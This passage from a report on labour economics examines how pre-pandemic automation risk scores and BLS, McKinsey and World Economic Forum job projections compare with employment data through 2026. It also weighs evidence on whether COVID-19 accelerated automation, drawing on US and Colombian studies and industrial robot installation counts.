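The survey also spreads sudden changes over several years. BLS's *Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* (2021) explains that each year's estimates pool six survey rounds from a three-year period. Five of the six rounds behind the May 2020 figures took place before the pandemic, and BLS scaled the totals to the average of November 2019 and May 2020. The published drop for 2020 is therefore smaller than the real one. The pooling also helps explain why employment in low-applicability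 jobs appears to have fallen again in 2021, when the economy was recovering. A sudden effect of AI in 2024 would show up just as slowly.

### The jobs in between

Broady and colleagues used only the occupations with the 40 highest and 40 lowest scores, so their sample leaves out the middle of the ranking. Cashiers, waiters, bookkeeping clerks, truck drivers and software developers are all missing. The occupations in the sample held about 12 million jobs in 2019, fewer than one in ten in the United States. The 36 high-risk occupations were included because Copilot was either very useful or nearly useless for them, so they can't represent all the jobs that Frey and Osborne considered high-risk.

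The economist Gad Levanon (2026) used a wider set of occupations from the same BLS survey, with data up to 2025. He compared growth in 2015–19 with growth in 2023–25 and excluded 2020–22 as noise. He also subtracted the average growth of the industries that employ each occupation, to separate changes in the occupation from changes in its industries. Customer service representatives went from growing 3.2 percent a year to shrinking 4.2 percent a year. Bookkeeping clerks and office supervisors also went from growth to decline, while engineers, lawyers and operations managers grew faster than before.

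Levanon then compared two newer AI exposure scores with growth in 29 groups of white-collar occupations. A score that predicted job losses would have a clearly negative correlation with growth. Felten, Raj and Seamans's score had a correlation of +0.28, so more exposed occupations tended to grow slightly faster. The correlation for Tyna Eloundou and colleagues' score, built for language models, was close to zero, at +0.05.

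Levanon's results suggest that Frey and Osborne's scores, which he did not test, would have done better among office jobs, because they rate most clerical work as high-risk and most management and engineering as low-risk. They would have done worse in warehouses. Forklift operators, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 0.93, had roughly flat employment in 2023–25 after the adjustment for industry, and Broady and colleagues found 28 percent more of them in 2024 than in 2019.

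Dropping the pandemic years does not remove the pandemic's effects. If firms hired too many customer service staff in 2021 and let them go in 2023, the cuts fall inside Levanon's second period. The industry adjustment won't account for this if firms in many industries did the same thing. Levanon also acknowledges that white-collar hiring slowed across the economy in those years, that higher interest rates hurt lending jobs, and that his method cannot show that any break began when generative AI arrived.

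### Where the bottlenecks gave way

The old scores fit the recent data badly both because of the pandemic and because technology has overcome some of the creative and social bottlenecks to automation that the 2013 scores assumed. Those scores had rated journalists, software engineers and art directors among the safe jobs.

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne revisited all three bottlenecks in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They concluded that AI could now handle many on-screen social tasks, and proposed that any task someone can do remotely can potentially be automated. They also accepted that AI could do creative work that recombines existing ideas, such as a sequel. They expected people to keep work that depends on long-standing in-person relationships, work that requires ideas with no precedent, and physical work where a mistake could kill someone.

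Frey and Osborne did not expect mass job losses to follow. They compared language models to satellite navigation, which let ordinary drivers compete with experienced taxi drivers. In earlier research, Frey and colleagues had found that when Uber entered a US city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent but their jobs did not disappear. Frey and Osborne thought writers and designers would face the same kind of competition from newcomers. A probability of automation does not measure this outcome, in which jobs remain but pay less.

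Frey and Osborne also doubted in 2023 that larger models would extend the reach of automation much further. That now looks wrong, at least for programming. Broady and colleagues cite Spotify's announcement in February 2026 that its best developers had not written a line of code since December. They argue that all three bottlenecks to automation have eased. In one study they review, language models answered 82 percent of questions correctly on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with an average of 56 percent for people. In another, people found jokes by an early version of ChatGPT at least as funny as jokes by humans.

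Their evidence on physical work consists mostly of demonstrations, such as a four-legged robot that plays badminton and a humanoid that recovers when it drops something. Such robots are still some way from cleaning a hotel room at a lower cost than a housekeeper. Choosing the right answer to a question about a colleague's feelings is also easier than calming an angry customer. The evidence that the bottlenecks have weakened is strongest for writing and coding, where people already use AI to do the work.

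The 70 occupations give a rough idea of whether this is reflected in employment. The table splits each of Frey and Osborne's groups by AI applicability and gives the unweighted average change in employment, with the number of occupations in brackets.

| Risk group | Highest AI applicability | Lowest AI applicability |
|---|---|---|
| High | −2% (15) | −3% (21) |
| High, leaving out models | −11% (14) | −3% (21) |
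| Moderate | −1% (9) | −11% (9) |
| Low | +2% (12) | +27% (4) |

Twelve of the 16 low-risk occupations are among those where Copilot is most useful. They include writers, editors and management analysts, and they grew by an average of only 2 percent. The low-risk group's published growth of 8 percent comes mainly from four occupations that require physical presence: prosthodontists, oral surgeons, fire-service supervisors and ship engineers. Frey and Osborne were right that these jobs were safe, but four occupations are far too few to establish a general rule.

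Among occupations that use language heavily, their scores still separate those that lost jobs from those that gained them. Excluding people who work as models, employment fell 11 percent in the high-risk occupations and rose slightly in the low-risk ones. But several of the steepest falls began long before 2019. Between 1999 and 2018, according to Handel, employment fell 90 percent for telephone operators, 71 percent for switchboard operators and 66 percent for telemarketers. Telemarketing employment then fell by about half in the five years to 2024, roughly as much as in the decade before 2018, so its decline seems to have sped up.

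### Telling the two errors apart

The pandemic made employment a poor test of the scores, but it did not make them less accurate about what machines can do. Language models did make some scores inaccurate, whether or not anyone had yet lost a job. Writers, for example, have a score of 0.038, which is out of date now that they rank among the occupations where Copilot is most useful. Employment figures alone would not show this, because writers' employment rose by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024.

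Timing partly separates the two errors. Language models could not have caused the falls of 2020 and 2021, which are by far the largest in Broady and colleagues' totals. Employment in the high-applicability occupations peaked at 8.66 million in 2023 and fell about half a percent to 8.62 million in 2024. If the failure of the bottlenecks was reducing employment by then, the effect on the total was still small.

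Pay also helps distinguish a shortage of workers from a fall in demand, because a shortage pushes pay up and a fall in demand holds it down. Dishwashers have a high risk score of 0.77, and their employment fell by 8 percent between 2019 and 2024. Their pay rose by 36 percent, compared with an average of 26 percent for the high-risk group, which looks more like restaurants struggling to hire than like machines replacing dishwashers. Pay is an imperfect guide, since average pay also rises when the lowest-paid workers leave, and prices rose quickly in those years.

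Frey and Osborne gave interpreters and translators a moderate 0.38 probability of automation. Employment in the occupation grew by 49 percent between 2008 and 2018, then fell by 9 percent from 2019 to 2024, while pay rose by only 14 percent. The fall in employment and the slow pay growth fit lower demand, and Levanon considers translators and graphic designers the clearest cases of generative AI reducing employment. But the BLS survey does not count freelancers, so a translator who leaves an agency to work independently appears as a lost job. Levanon therefore treats the measured decline as an upper limit on the actual one.

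## Job projections revised because of the pandemic

Official projections give an end year and a number of jobs, so anyone can check them, whereas Frey and Osborne's undated scores are hard to prove wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its projections for 2019 to 2029 in September 2020, using pre-pandemic data. BLS revised the outlook twice in the next twelve months, first with two pandemic scenarios in early 2021 and then with a new set of projections for 2020 to 2030. The revisions have so far been more accurate than the original projections for restaurant jobs but less accurate for retail jobs.

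### From the labour force to occupations

When it published the scenarios, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explained that it makes its projections in six steps. It projects the labour force, the economy as a whole, final demand, industry output, industry employment and, last, employment in each occupation. Each step uses the results of the one before, and BLS may repeat the sequence until the figures are consistent.

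In BLS projections, the size of the labour force largely determines the total number of jobs. BLS projects how many people will be working or looking for work in the final year and, because it assumes full employment, counts nearly all of them as employed. It therefore never projects an overall shortage or surplus of labour. BLS then works out where the jobs will be.

Final demand is spending by the last buyers of goods and services, such as households, governments, firms that invest and customers abroad. BLS sorts it into 153 categories, such as "purchased meals and beverages", and assigns each category to one or more of 205 sectors. It then uses an input–output model, which describes how much each industry buys from the others, to turn the spending into output and jobs. If people spend less on restaurant meals, the model also projects fewer jobs at the restaurants' suppliers.

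To get from industries to occupations, BLS uses a table called the National Employment Matrix. It gives each occupation's share of the jobs in each industry, which BLS calls the industry's staffing pattern:

jobs in an occupation = sum over all industries of (jobs in the industry × the occupation's share of them) + the self-employed

Suppose a restaurant industry has 1,000 jobs, 200 of them for waiters. If customers spend 7 percent less and jobs fall in proportion, the industry's total drops to 930 jobs, including 186 for waiters. If restaurants also let customers order by phone, and this replaces enough waiters to lower their share of the industry's jobs from 20 to 19 percent, about 177 waiters remain.

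### The two pandemic scenarios

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) baseline projected that total employment would grow by 3.7 percent from 2019 to 2029. The next full set of projections was not due until September 2021, so BLS produced interim scenarios. These changed only final demand and staffing patterns, according to *Pandemic Alternate Scenarios Projections*. Projected total growth was 2.9 percent in the moderate scenario and 1.9 percent in the strong one.

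For the moderate scenario, BLS assumed that many people would keep working from home. They would commute less, take fewer business trips and buy fewer lunches near the office, and firms would build fewer offices. Spending on groceries, computer services and medical research would rise. For the strong scenario, BLS also assumed that many people would keep avoiding crowds and strangers for years, so theatres, sports venues and hotels would lose customers.

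BLS turned these stories into percentage changes in what buyers would spend in 2029, compared with the baseline. The main ones were as follows.

| Spending in 2029 compared with the baseline | Moderate scenario | Strong scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant meals and drinks | −7% | −12% |
| Hotels and other accommodation | −7% | −12% |
| Air travel | −5% | −10% |
| General merchandise and most other shops | −5% | −10% |
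| Food and beverage shops | +5% | +5% |
| Postal and delivery services | +13% | +30% |
| Computer systems design | +5% | +10% |

These percentages are assumptions, and most of those in the moderate scenario are 5 percent up or down. BLS used the scenarios to find the occupations whose future had become hardest to predict, not to give precise estimates. It measured this uncertainty by how far the three projections differed. Employment of restaurant hosts and hostesses was projected to grow 8.2 percent in the baseline, but to fall 10.8 percent in the moderate scenario and 18.0 percent in the strong one. For chief executives the figures were −10.0, −9.9 and −10.2 percent, so by this measure the pandemic had added almost no uncertainty.

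BLS also assumed that the pandemic would speed up some kinds of automation, and it built this into its staffing patterns. In the moderate scenario, retail employment in 2029 was 2.1 percent lower than in the baseline, but the number of cashiers was 7.4 percent lower. Most of the difference for cashiers therefore came from BLS's judgement that shops would install more self-checkouts and take more contactless payments. For waiters and waitresses, the split between lower industry employment and changed staffing patterns was more even. Restaurant employment was 5.6 percent lower than in the baseline, and the number of waiters and waitresses was 9.0 percent lower.

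### A new decade with a low starting point

For the 2020 to 2030 projections, BLS repeated all six steps with information up to June 2021. It projected that total employment would grow by 7.7 percent, twice as fast as in the baseline. Projected growth was faster because the starting year was 2020, so the recovery counted as growth, as in the Chicago Fed comparison, and not because BLS had become more optimistic.

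The distortion was largest in the industries the pandemic hit hardest. Employment in hotels and similar businesses fell by 544,200, or 27.1 percent, from 2019 to 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected 1.80 million jobs there in 2030, about 23 percent more than in 2020 but about 10 percent fewer than in 2019. BLS therefore advised against comparing growth rates across sets of projections and instead compared the projected number of jobs in the final year.

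Some of the new figures reversed assumptions BLS had made only a few months earlier. In the strong scenario, BLS projected that 22 percent of hotel desk clerks' jobs would be gone by 2029, partly because guests would check in at kiosks and open their rooms by phone. After looking at how many hotels were adopting such kiosks, BLS concluded that they would not become widespread and returned its projection almost exactly to the baseline of 257,400 jobs. BLS had also cut leisure travel in the strong scenario, but now projected a full recovery by 2030.

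Other projections changed for reasons that had little to do with the pandemic. For 2029, BLS projected 1.79 million software developers in its baseline and 1.85 million in its strong scenario, which assumed a large and lasting shift to telework. Its next set of projections had 2.26 million in 2030. The shift to telework added only 66,000 developers in the strong scenario, so it can't explain most of the 472,000 gap between the baseline and the next set. BLS warned that its model has too many inputs to isolate the effect of a single factor on the difference between two sets.

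### Restaurants, shops and the actual numbers

The latest detailed industry figures come from *The Employment Situation* (2026), BLS's monthly jobs report, and cover October 2026. The table compares them with the final-year figures from each version of the projections, in millions of jobs. The restaurant figures include bars. The comparison is approximate because BLS has adopted newer industry definitions since it made the projections.

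| Industry | Baseline, 2029 | Moderate scenario, 2029 | Strong scenario, 2029 | Next set, 2030 | Actual, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 12.94 | 12.22 | 11.69 | 12.16 | 12.38 |
| Retail trade | 15.28 | 14.96 | 14.51 | 14.27 | 15.50 |
| Air transportation | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Computer systems design | 2.78 | 2.84 | 2.90 | 2.71 | 2.35 |

For restaurants, the moderate scenario has come closest so far. Actual employment is about 163,000 above the scenario's figure for 2029, 226,000 above the figure for 2030 in the next set of projections, and 558,000 below the baseline. To reach the baseline, restaurants would have to add about 200,000 jobs a year, but they added 57,000 in the year to October 2026.

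Today's job count is not quite comparable with projections for 2029. BLS does not project the years in between, but a straight line from 2019 to 2029 gives a rough idea of where each version would be by now. On that basis, restaurants would have had 12.70 million jobs in October 2026 in the baseline, 12.18 million in the moderate scenario and 11.79 million in the strong one. The moderate scenario is again the closest, but only modestly closer than the baseline. Actual employment was 205,000 above the moderate scenario and 319,000 below the baseline.

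A data revision changed which projection was closer to actual restaurant employment. In January 2026, FRED's *All Employees, Food Services and Drinking Places* (2026), a page in the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, listed restaurant employment in October 2025 as 12,480,500. BLS has since corrected its survey against near-complete counts from unemployment insurance tax records, as it does every year, lowering the October figure to 12,326,500. The January figure was closer to the baseline's straight line than to the moderate scenario's, while the corrected figure is closer to the moderate scenario's.

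In retail, the baseline has come closest and the newest set is the furthest off. Retailers employed 15.50 million people in October 2026, more than any version's figure for the end of the decade. They would have to cut more than 1.2 million jobs in about four years to reach the 14.27 million in the 2020 to 2030 set, but they added 63,000 in the past year. November's figures change little. *Shockingly Weak Jobs Report Shows Growth Stalled in November* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in retail and 31,000 in leisure and hospitality, which includes restaurants.

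BLS probably put too much weight on shopping habits formed while people were avoiding shops. It cited research showing that the share of the 500 largest retailers with stores that offered kerbside pickup rose from 7 percent before the pandemic to nearly 44 percent by mid-2020, and a survey in which nearly three quarters of those who had tried a new way of shopping meant to keep it up. The habits may have lasted without eliminating many jobs, since workers still have to collect and pack online orders. BLS expected this to create work for stockers and order fillers, but not enough to offset the losses elsewhere in retail. In August 2026 it all but abandoned its projection of a steep decline, and it now expects retail to lose only 27,500 jobs, or 0.2 percent, by 2035.

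Employment in air transportation also exceeded every version of the projections. It is about 14 percent higher than in 2019, though BLS had assumed in both scenarios and in the next set of projections that videoconferences would permanently replace some business trips. Employment in computer systems design has lagged the projections. The baseline projected 26 percent growth over the decade, and BLS expected telework to add to that. The industry has grown about 7 percent, and it lost 26,000 jobs in the year to October 2026. Generative AI may be part of the reason, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom.

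Payrolls grew 4.5 percent, from 152.5 million in February 2020 to 159.3 million in October 2026, which already exceeds the 3.7 percent that BLS projected for the whole decade in its baseline. The comparison is loose because the projection also counts the self-employed. In BLS's method the labour force determines total employment, so the excess suggests that more people were available to work than BLS expected. Retailers and airlines may have beaten their projections partly because total employment did. Restaurants and computer firms fell short of the baseline despite the stronger overall growth, which makes their shortfalls more informative.

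The moderate scenario's reasoning about restaurants may still have been wrong. BLS assumed that office workers buying fewer lunches would hold down restaurant jobs, but staff shortages or higher menu prices would do the same. The scenario also projected that air travel and most shops would lose jobs relative to the baseline, but they gained.

In its February 2022 comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics described the 2020 to 2030 projections as "validating the direction of most expected impacts" in the scenarios. This is weak support for the scenarios, because the same programme produced both using many of the same assumptions about telework and online shopping. If those assumptions were wrong, both would be wrong in the same direction, as they were for retail.

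The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) can check its projections more fully once the decade they cover is over. In Handel's comparison for 2008 to 2018, large errors in single occupations mostly cancelled out. The BLS *Industry Projections Evaluation* compares projections for 2014 to 2024, a decade that includes the pandemic, with the outcome. BLS had expected retail to hold 10.8 percent of all jobs in 2024, but the actual share was 9.8 percent. The projected shares were too low for construction (4.6 percent against an actual 5.2 percent) and manufacturing (7.6 percent against 8.1 percent). BLS made these projections before the pandemic and overestimated retail, but it seems to have underestimated retail in later projections that took the pandemic into account. The pandemic may not explain the earlier error, since online shopping was already growing before 2020.

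### McKinsey's revision

Consultancies had also made forecasts before the pandemic, and McKinsey published a revision in 2021. McKinsey's 2017 report, *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, estimated that between 75 million and 375 million people worldwide would need to change occupational categories by 2030, a range wide enough to be consistent with very different outcomes.

McKinsey Global Institute's *The future of work after COVID-19* covered eight countries that together produce 62 percent of the world's output, among them the United States, China, India and Germany. McKinsey's researchers rated more than 800 occupations by how closely people work with colleagues and customers, then grouped the occupations into ten kinds of workplace. They expected the pandemic to cause the most change in jobs with the most physical contact, through remote work, online shopping and faster automation.

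McKinsey's 2021 report "The Future of Work after COVID-19" estimated that more than 100 million workers in eight countries, or 1 in 16, would have to find a different occupation by 2030. The number of such workers was 12 percent higher than in McKinsey's pre-pandemic estimate for the same countries, and up to 25 percent higher in the advanced economies. Across the eight countries, the share of workers who would have to switch rose from about 1 in 18 to 1 in 16, an increase of less than one percentage point.

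The bigger change was in the outlook for low-wage workers. Before the pandemic, McKinsey expected net job losses mainly in middle-wage factory and office work, with low-wage jobs still growing, so a displaced data-entry worker could move into retail or home healthcare. In the revision, nearly all the growth in labour demand was in high-wage jobs. More than half of the low-wage workers who lost their jobs might then have to move into a higher pay bracket, and many would need new skills to do so.

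Some of the revised projections are of job numbers, which can be checked against government surveys. McKinsey wrote that US customer service and food service jobs could fall by 4.3 million and that transportation jobs could grow by nearly 800,000. The projection period has four years left, and the early results are mixed. Transportation and warehousing gained jobs during the pandemic, and the number of customer service representatives has since fallen, but restaurants and bars have about 320,000 more jobs than in 2019.

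Even this check is uncertain because the 4.3 million comes from a passage comparing McKinsey's new estimates with its pre-pandemic ones. The number could mean a fall from actual employment or a shortfall from the earlier forecast. In the second case, restaurants could add jobs and the new forecast could still be correct.

Nobody will be able to check McKinsey's projection that 100 million workers would need to change occupation by 2030, because surveys can show how many people did so but not how many had to. In the hiring boom of late 2021, for example, many people moved because better jobs were available. Their moves would have raised the count, although McKinsey was projecting moves forced by falling demand for workers' old jobs.

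### The World Economic Forum's forecasts

In *The Future of Jobs Report 2018*, the World Economic Forum estimated that by 2022 machines could displace 75 million jobs while 133 million new roles emerged. In the 2020 edition, published during the pandemic, it estimated that 85 million jobs could be displaced and 97 million new roles could emerge by 2025. For both reports, the Forum surveyed large employers about their plans and scaled the results up to a larger workforce.

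The expected net gain fell from 58 million jobs to 12 million between the two reports. The reports cover different years and different groups of countries, so the drop is not the Forum's estimate of the pandemic's effect. Many of the plans employers described in 2018 were no longer relevant by the summer of 2020, when hotels and airlines were trying to stay in business.

It is still unclear whether the World Economic Forum's forecasts for 2022 and 2025 were right, because they predicted how many jobs would be created and how many lost, while statistical agencies mostly count the net change. A net gain of 58 million jobs could mean 133 million created and 75 million lost, or 60 million created and 2 million lost. The US government counts how many people quit and how many lose their jobs each month, but not which of those jobs were automated. The net change is also a poor test of the forecasts,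 since employment grows with the population and fell in 2020 because of the virus.

Both reports named occupations that the Forum expected to shrink, including data-entry clerks and bookkeeping clerks. This narrower claim can be checked because national surveys count people in those jobs. Levanon found a recent decline in US bookkeeping clerks, which fits the Forum's list, though cuts after the hiring boom could also explain it.

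## Whether the pandemic sped up automation

In the summer of 2020, several groups of economists predicted that the pandemic would speed up automation. That spring, jobs that machines could do had disappeared faster than others in the United States and Colombia, but researchers have found it much harder to show that machines took over the work. By 2021, employers in several countries were complaining that they could not fill their vacancies, many of which were for the kinds of jobs that forecasters had expected to disappear.

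### The case for faster automation

The prediction rests on a comparison of costs. Bonilla-Mejía, Flórez and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Covid-19 Pandemic Fast-Tracking Automation in Developing Countries?*, took a rule for it from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. If a machine is able to do a task, a firm will use the machine when

R < W / γ

R is the cost of having the machine do one unit of the task, W is the wage, and γ is the number of units a worker completes in the time the wage pays for. In an invented example, a restaurant cashier earns $12 an hour and takes 40 orders an hour, so each order costs 30 cents. An ordering kiosk would cost 33 cents an order, so the owner keeps the cashier. In a pandemic, sick leave, protective screens and the risk of a forced closure add $2 to the cost of an hour's work. This raises the cashier's cost to 35 cents an order and makes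 the kiosk cheaper. Average wages would show only part of this extra cost, as Bonilla-Mejía and colleagues point out, so researchers mostly looked at which jobs disappeared.

Many people expected the pandemic to speed up automation, according to a later *Free exchange* column in The Economist. The column quoted a highly cited paper from mid-2020 that argued covid-19 "may accelerate the automation of jobs".

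The economists Alex Chernoff and Casey Warman looked for the jobs where the pandemic would give employers the most reason to automate, those with both a high potential for automation and a high risk of infection. Women with low pay and little education were especially likely to hold these jobs. The study identified where the pandemic might lead to automation but did not test whether it had.

Song, Beaulieu and colleagues (2023) later drew up a more detailed list, using O\*NET's ratings of exposure to disease and physical closeness to other people. They found that 124 of 775 US occupations, including waiters, cashiers, dishwashers and cleaners, scored above average for both infection and automation risk. These occupations accounted for about 37 million jobs, or 24 percent of the total. Their median pay averaged $18.10 an hour, compared with $33.10 in occupations that scored low on both. Most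 health workers faced a high risk of infection but a low risk of automation, while many transport workers faced a low risk of infection but a high risk of automation.

Earlier recessions gave economists a second reason to expect faster automation. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all the losses in routine occupations over about 35 years had come during downturns. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found from job advertisements that employers in the US cities hit hardest by the Great Recession of 2007–09 raised their skill requirements and kept them higher for years. In a recession, a firm's revenue falls but its wages usually don't, so labour becomes relatively expensive. Firms that have already laid people off can also reorganise the work without dismissing anyone else.

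A recession can also delay automation, because a firm with few customers has little reason to buy machines. Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu weighed the two effects in a 2020 model and concluded that uncertainty about workers would increase automation on balance. Their result is theoretical and depends on how much firms value machines as insurance against that uncertainty.

### "Forced automation" in the US data

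*"Forced Automation" by COVID-19?* (Ding and Saenz Molina, 2020), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, was an early attempt to find the effect in US employment data. The term "forced automation" comes from David Autor and Elisabeth Reynolds. The paper described employers who had laid off staff and might buy machines instead of rehiring. Others, such as meatpackers, also had reason to automate because they had plenty of orders but too few healthy workers.

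One study matched Frey and Osborne's scores to the U.S. government's monthly household survey and called an occupation automatable if it scored 0.7 or more. In January 2020, 61.3 million jobs were in the automatable group. The other 91.1 million, including those Frey and Osborne had rated medium-risk, formed the comparison group. By April, employment had fallen 21.9 percent in the automatable group and 10.6 percent in the comparison group. By August, the gap had shrunk from 11.3 percentage points to 4.2, which was equivalent to about 2.6 million jobs.

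Automatable jobs were also more vulnerable to the lockdowns. Working from home was impossible in 76.8 percent of them, compared with 49.6 percent of other jobs, and 37.7 percent were in the hardest-hit service industries, compared with 19.2 percent. Ding and Saenz Molina therefore repeated the comparison within groups of similarly vulnerable jobs.

| Jobs compared | Extra loss in automatable jobs, January to August 2020 (points) |
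|---|---|
| All jobs | 4.2 |
| Cannot be done from home | 5.7 |
| Can be done from home | −0.6 |
| High risk of infection | 7.3 |
| Low risk of infection | 4.3 |
| Hardest-hit services | 6.9 |
| Outside services | 5.8 |

They took the remaining gaps as a sign that the pandemic had sped up automation, and answered their question about forced automation with "a tentative yes". They acknowledged that they could not observe whether any job had been automated.

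The groups are too broad to support much more than that. Jobs that people can't do from home include both waiting tables and nursing, and in April 2020 governments closed restaurants and kept hospitals open, so a gap between waiters and nurses would have appeared even without automation. Among jobs that people could do from home, automatable ones did slightly better than the rest. That counts against a general rush to automate, since software can do much office work without any new machinery. A defender of the thesis could reply that infection gave employers no reason to replace people who were working from home. But in that case forced automation and lockdowns would produce the same pattern, so employment figures alone cannot separate them.

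The gap was also much smaller when Ding and Saenz Molina sorted jobs by how routine they were instead of by Frey and Osborne's scores. They suggest that the pandemic hit service workers such as waiters especially hard, and their measure counts many of those jobs as non-routine. This weakens the comparison with earlier recessions, because evidence from those recessions is mainly about routine jobs.

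### Whether the losses would be permanent

To judge whether the lost jobs would return, Ding and Saenz Molina looked at the Great Recession. Between 2007 and 2010, employment fell 9.7 percent in automatable occupations and 0.4 percent in the others. By 2018, it was 1.0 percent above its 2007 level in automatable occupations and 11.0 percent above it in the others. They concluded that the losses had become largely permanent and warned that the same could happen after the pandemic.

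Their figures imply that the two groups grew at nearly the same rate after 2010, by about 12 and 11 percent. Automatable jobs fell behind in the recession and never caught up, but they did not keep falling behind. Some of the early losses came from the collapse in construction and manufacturing, which had little to do with new machines. Automation better explains some of the largest long-term declines, including those in payroll clerks, legal secretaries and telemarketers, although the fall in telemarketing also had other causes.

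By August 2020, almost 60 percent of the jobs lost by April in the pandemic recession had come back, whereas employment in the Great Recession took about two years just to reach its lowest point. Economists disagreed at the time about how many people would return to their old jobs. Jose Maria Barrero, Nick Bloom and Steven Davis estimated that 32 to 42 percent of pandemic layoffs would be permanent. Alexander Bartik and colleagues found that the vast majority of people newly claiming unemployment benefits that spring expected their employers to recall them.

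Ding and Saenz Molina had only seven months of data. Total US payrolls had returned to their February 2020 level by July 2022, so the prolonged slump that they thought would make the losses permanent did not happen.

### Colombia's vacancies and US job advertisements

Bonilla-Mejía and colleagues followed Colombia's labour market until 2021. Employers there must report their vacancies to the public employment service, and a monthly household survey counts people in work. The researchers adapted Nedelkoska and Quintini's risk scores to Colombia and applied them to nine broad occupational groups in 23 cities. They then ran an event study, a form of difference-in-differences that measures the gap between more and less affected groups separately in each month. In simplified form, their equation is

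ln(vacancies) = β × automation score + γ × COVID-19 deaths + occupation-and-city effect + month effect + error

The coefficient β varies by month and measures how vacancies in more automatable occupations changed relative to December 2019, while γ measures the effect of local deaths from the virus. The occupation-and-city effect removes permanent differences, such as Bogotá always having more office vacancies than a small city, and the month effect removes anything that affected every occupation equally.

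From April to August 2020, occupations one standard deviation more automatable than average had roughly 30 percent fewer vacancies (β was about −0.35 in the logarithmic equation). The gap narrowed to about 18 percent in November and widened to about 33 percent during the second wave of infections in January 2021. The gap in salaried employment was smaller, about 10 percent at its widest and 5 percent for much of the following year. Women and workers over 40 lost the most.

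The gap appeared only in sectors covered by Colombia's mobility restrictions, where it persisted after the restrictions ended. In sectors exempted as essential, such as agriculture, finance, utilities and public administration, automatable jobs did no worse than others. Bonilla-Mejía and colleagues suggest that firms were automating to protect themselves from future lockdowns. If firms had automated mainly because workers could fall ill, some gap should have appeared in the exempt sectors too. But lost customers could explain the pattern equally well, particularly in shops and restaurants that stayed quiet after they reopened.

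The timing also raises doubts, because a gap of about 12 percent in vacancies opened between January and March 2020, before most of the disruption. Firms may have stopped hiring when they heard the news from abroad, but they could hardly have installed machines so quickly. The nine occupational groups are also very broad, with cashiers and hairdressers in the same one.

Bonilla-Mejía and colleagues found that Colombia's investment in machinery recovered quickly after the lockdown and that its imports of goods associated with automation rose. These are national totals, so they do not show whether the buyers were the firms that had stopped hiring. Still, they are stronger evidence that the pandemic sped up automation than the early US data, which contained no information about equipment.

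Song and colleagues tested the infection argument more directly for the United States. Using online job advertisements from September 2016 to August 2021, they checked whether advertisements fell further in occupations that were both automatable and infectious than either trait alone would predict. The thesis requires this combined effect, which economists call an interaction, because a fall in all automatable jobs might reflect an old trend, and a fall in all infectious jobs might reflect lockdowns.

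During the pandemic, each extra point on the automation scale, on which the average worker scores 100, was associated with about 30 fewer advertisements a month for an occupation. Each extra point on the infection scale, which runs from 0 to 100, was associated with about 80 more, probably because hospitals needed staff. The interaction between the two scales was negative, as the thesis predicts, but it was only about one advertisement a month and was not statistically significant in the version Song and colleagues preferred. When they tracked the interaction over time, it stopped being significant after February 2021. They found little evidence that pandemic automation had substantially reduced demand for workers.

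Few job advertisements can mean that workers are staying put, and many can mean that they keep leaving. The data also end in August 2021, when a firm that ordered machines in 2020 might still have been installing them, so the results are stronger evidence against a large, fast effect than against a slow one.

### Toll booths and restaurants

In one well-documented case of automation replacing workers, the commission that runs the Pennsylvania Turnpike switched temporarily to cashless tolling in response to the virus. In June 2020 it decided to lay off 500 toll collectors permanently. Ding and Saenz Molina use the case to show how a temporary arrangement becomes permanent. They expect this to happen when suitable technology is readily available and the employer is satisfied with it.

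Toll collecting was unusually easy to automate because the job is mostly one short transaction, drivers don't need to deal with a person, and the whole road could change systems at once. The case shows that the pandemic could turn an available technology into lost jobs within months. But cashless tolling already existed, so those jobs might not have lasted long without the virus. If the commission would have switched a few years later anyway, the pandemic brought the layoffs forward without changing how many there were in the end.

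Ding and Saenz Molina counted waiters as automatable, and restaurant owners whose dining rooms had closed could have reopened with kiosks and phone ordering instead of waiters. Yet restaurants and bars now employ more people than they did in 2019. Software that takes orders replaces only part of a waiter's work, which also includes answering questions, carrying plates and clearing tables.

Restaurant employment has grown more slowly than total payrolls, so some owners may have found ways to manage with fewer people. The industry figure does not show how many of the returning workers were waiters. Hotels, another of Ding and Saenz Molina's examples, are similar, since BLS soon dropped its assumption that check-in kiosks would replace many desk clerks.

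### Robots before and after 2021

Machine sales are more direct evidence of automation than job losses. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body, counts the industrial robots that factories install each year. The table's figures for 2021, 2024 and 2025 come from the IFR's *World Robotics Report* (2022), *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) and *Press Releases* (2026). The other figures are calculated from the growth rates in the first two sources.

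| Year | Industrial robots installed worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 424,000 |
| 2020 | about 395,000 |
| 2021 | 517,385 |
| 2022 | about 553,000 |
| 2024 | 542,000 |
| 2025 | more than 600,000 |

Robot installations rose 31 percent in 2021, consistent with the predicted surge, but some of the increase was probably work that firms had postponed during a weak 2020. The Economist's *Is the pandemic accelerating automation?* (2021) reported that US imports of industrial robots fell 3 percent in 2020, and suggested that travel bans and quarantine made new machinery harder to install.

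Installations also grew faster before the pandemic. The 2024 total was more than double that of 2014, so the 2014 figure was below 271,000, and growth from 2014 to 2018 must have averaged at least 12 percent a year. From 2018 to 2025 it averaged about 5 percent. Measured from the low point of 2020, it averaged about 9 percent, still slower than before the pandemic. The pandemic may have kept growth from slowing further, but the totals show no lasting acceleration.

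These totals are a poor guide to what happened in any one country. China accounted for 54 percent of the robots installed in 2024. In the United States, where most of the forced-automation research took place, installations fell 9 percent that year to 34,200. They rose to 38,000 in 2025, with strong growth in the food industry, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). That was about the same as in 2023, so US installations were not rising steadily either.

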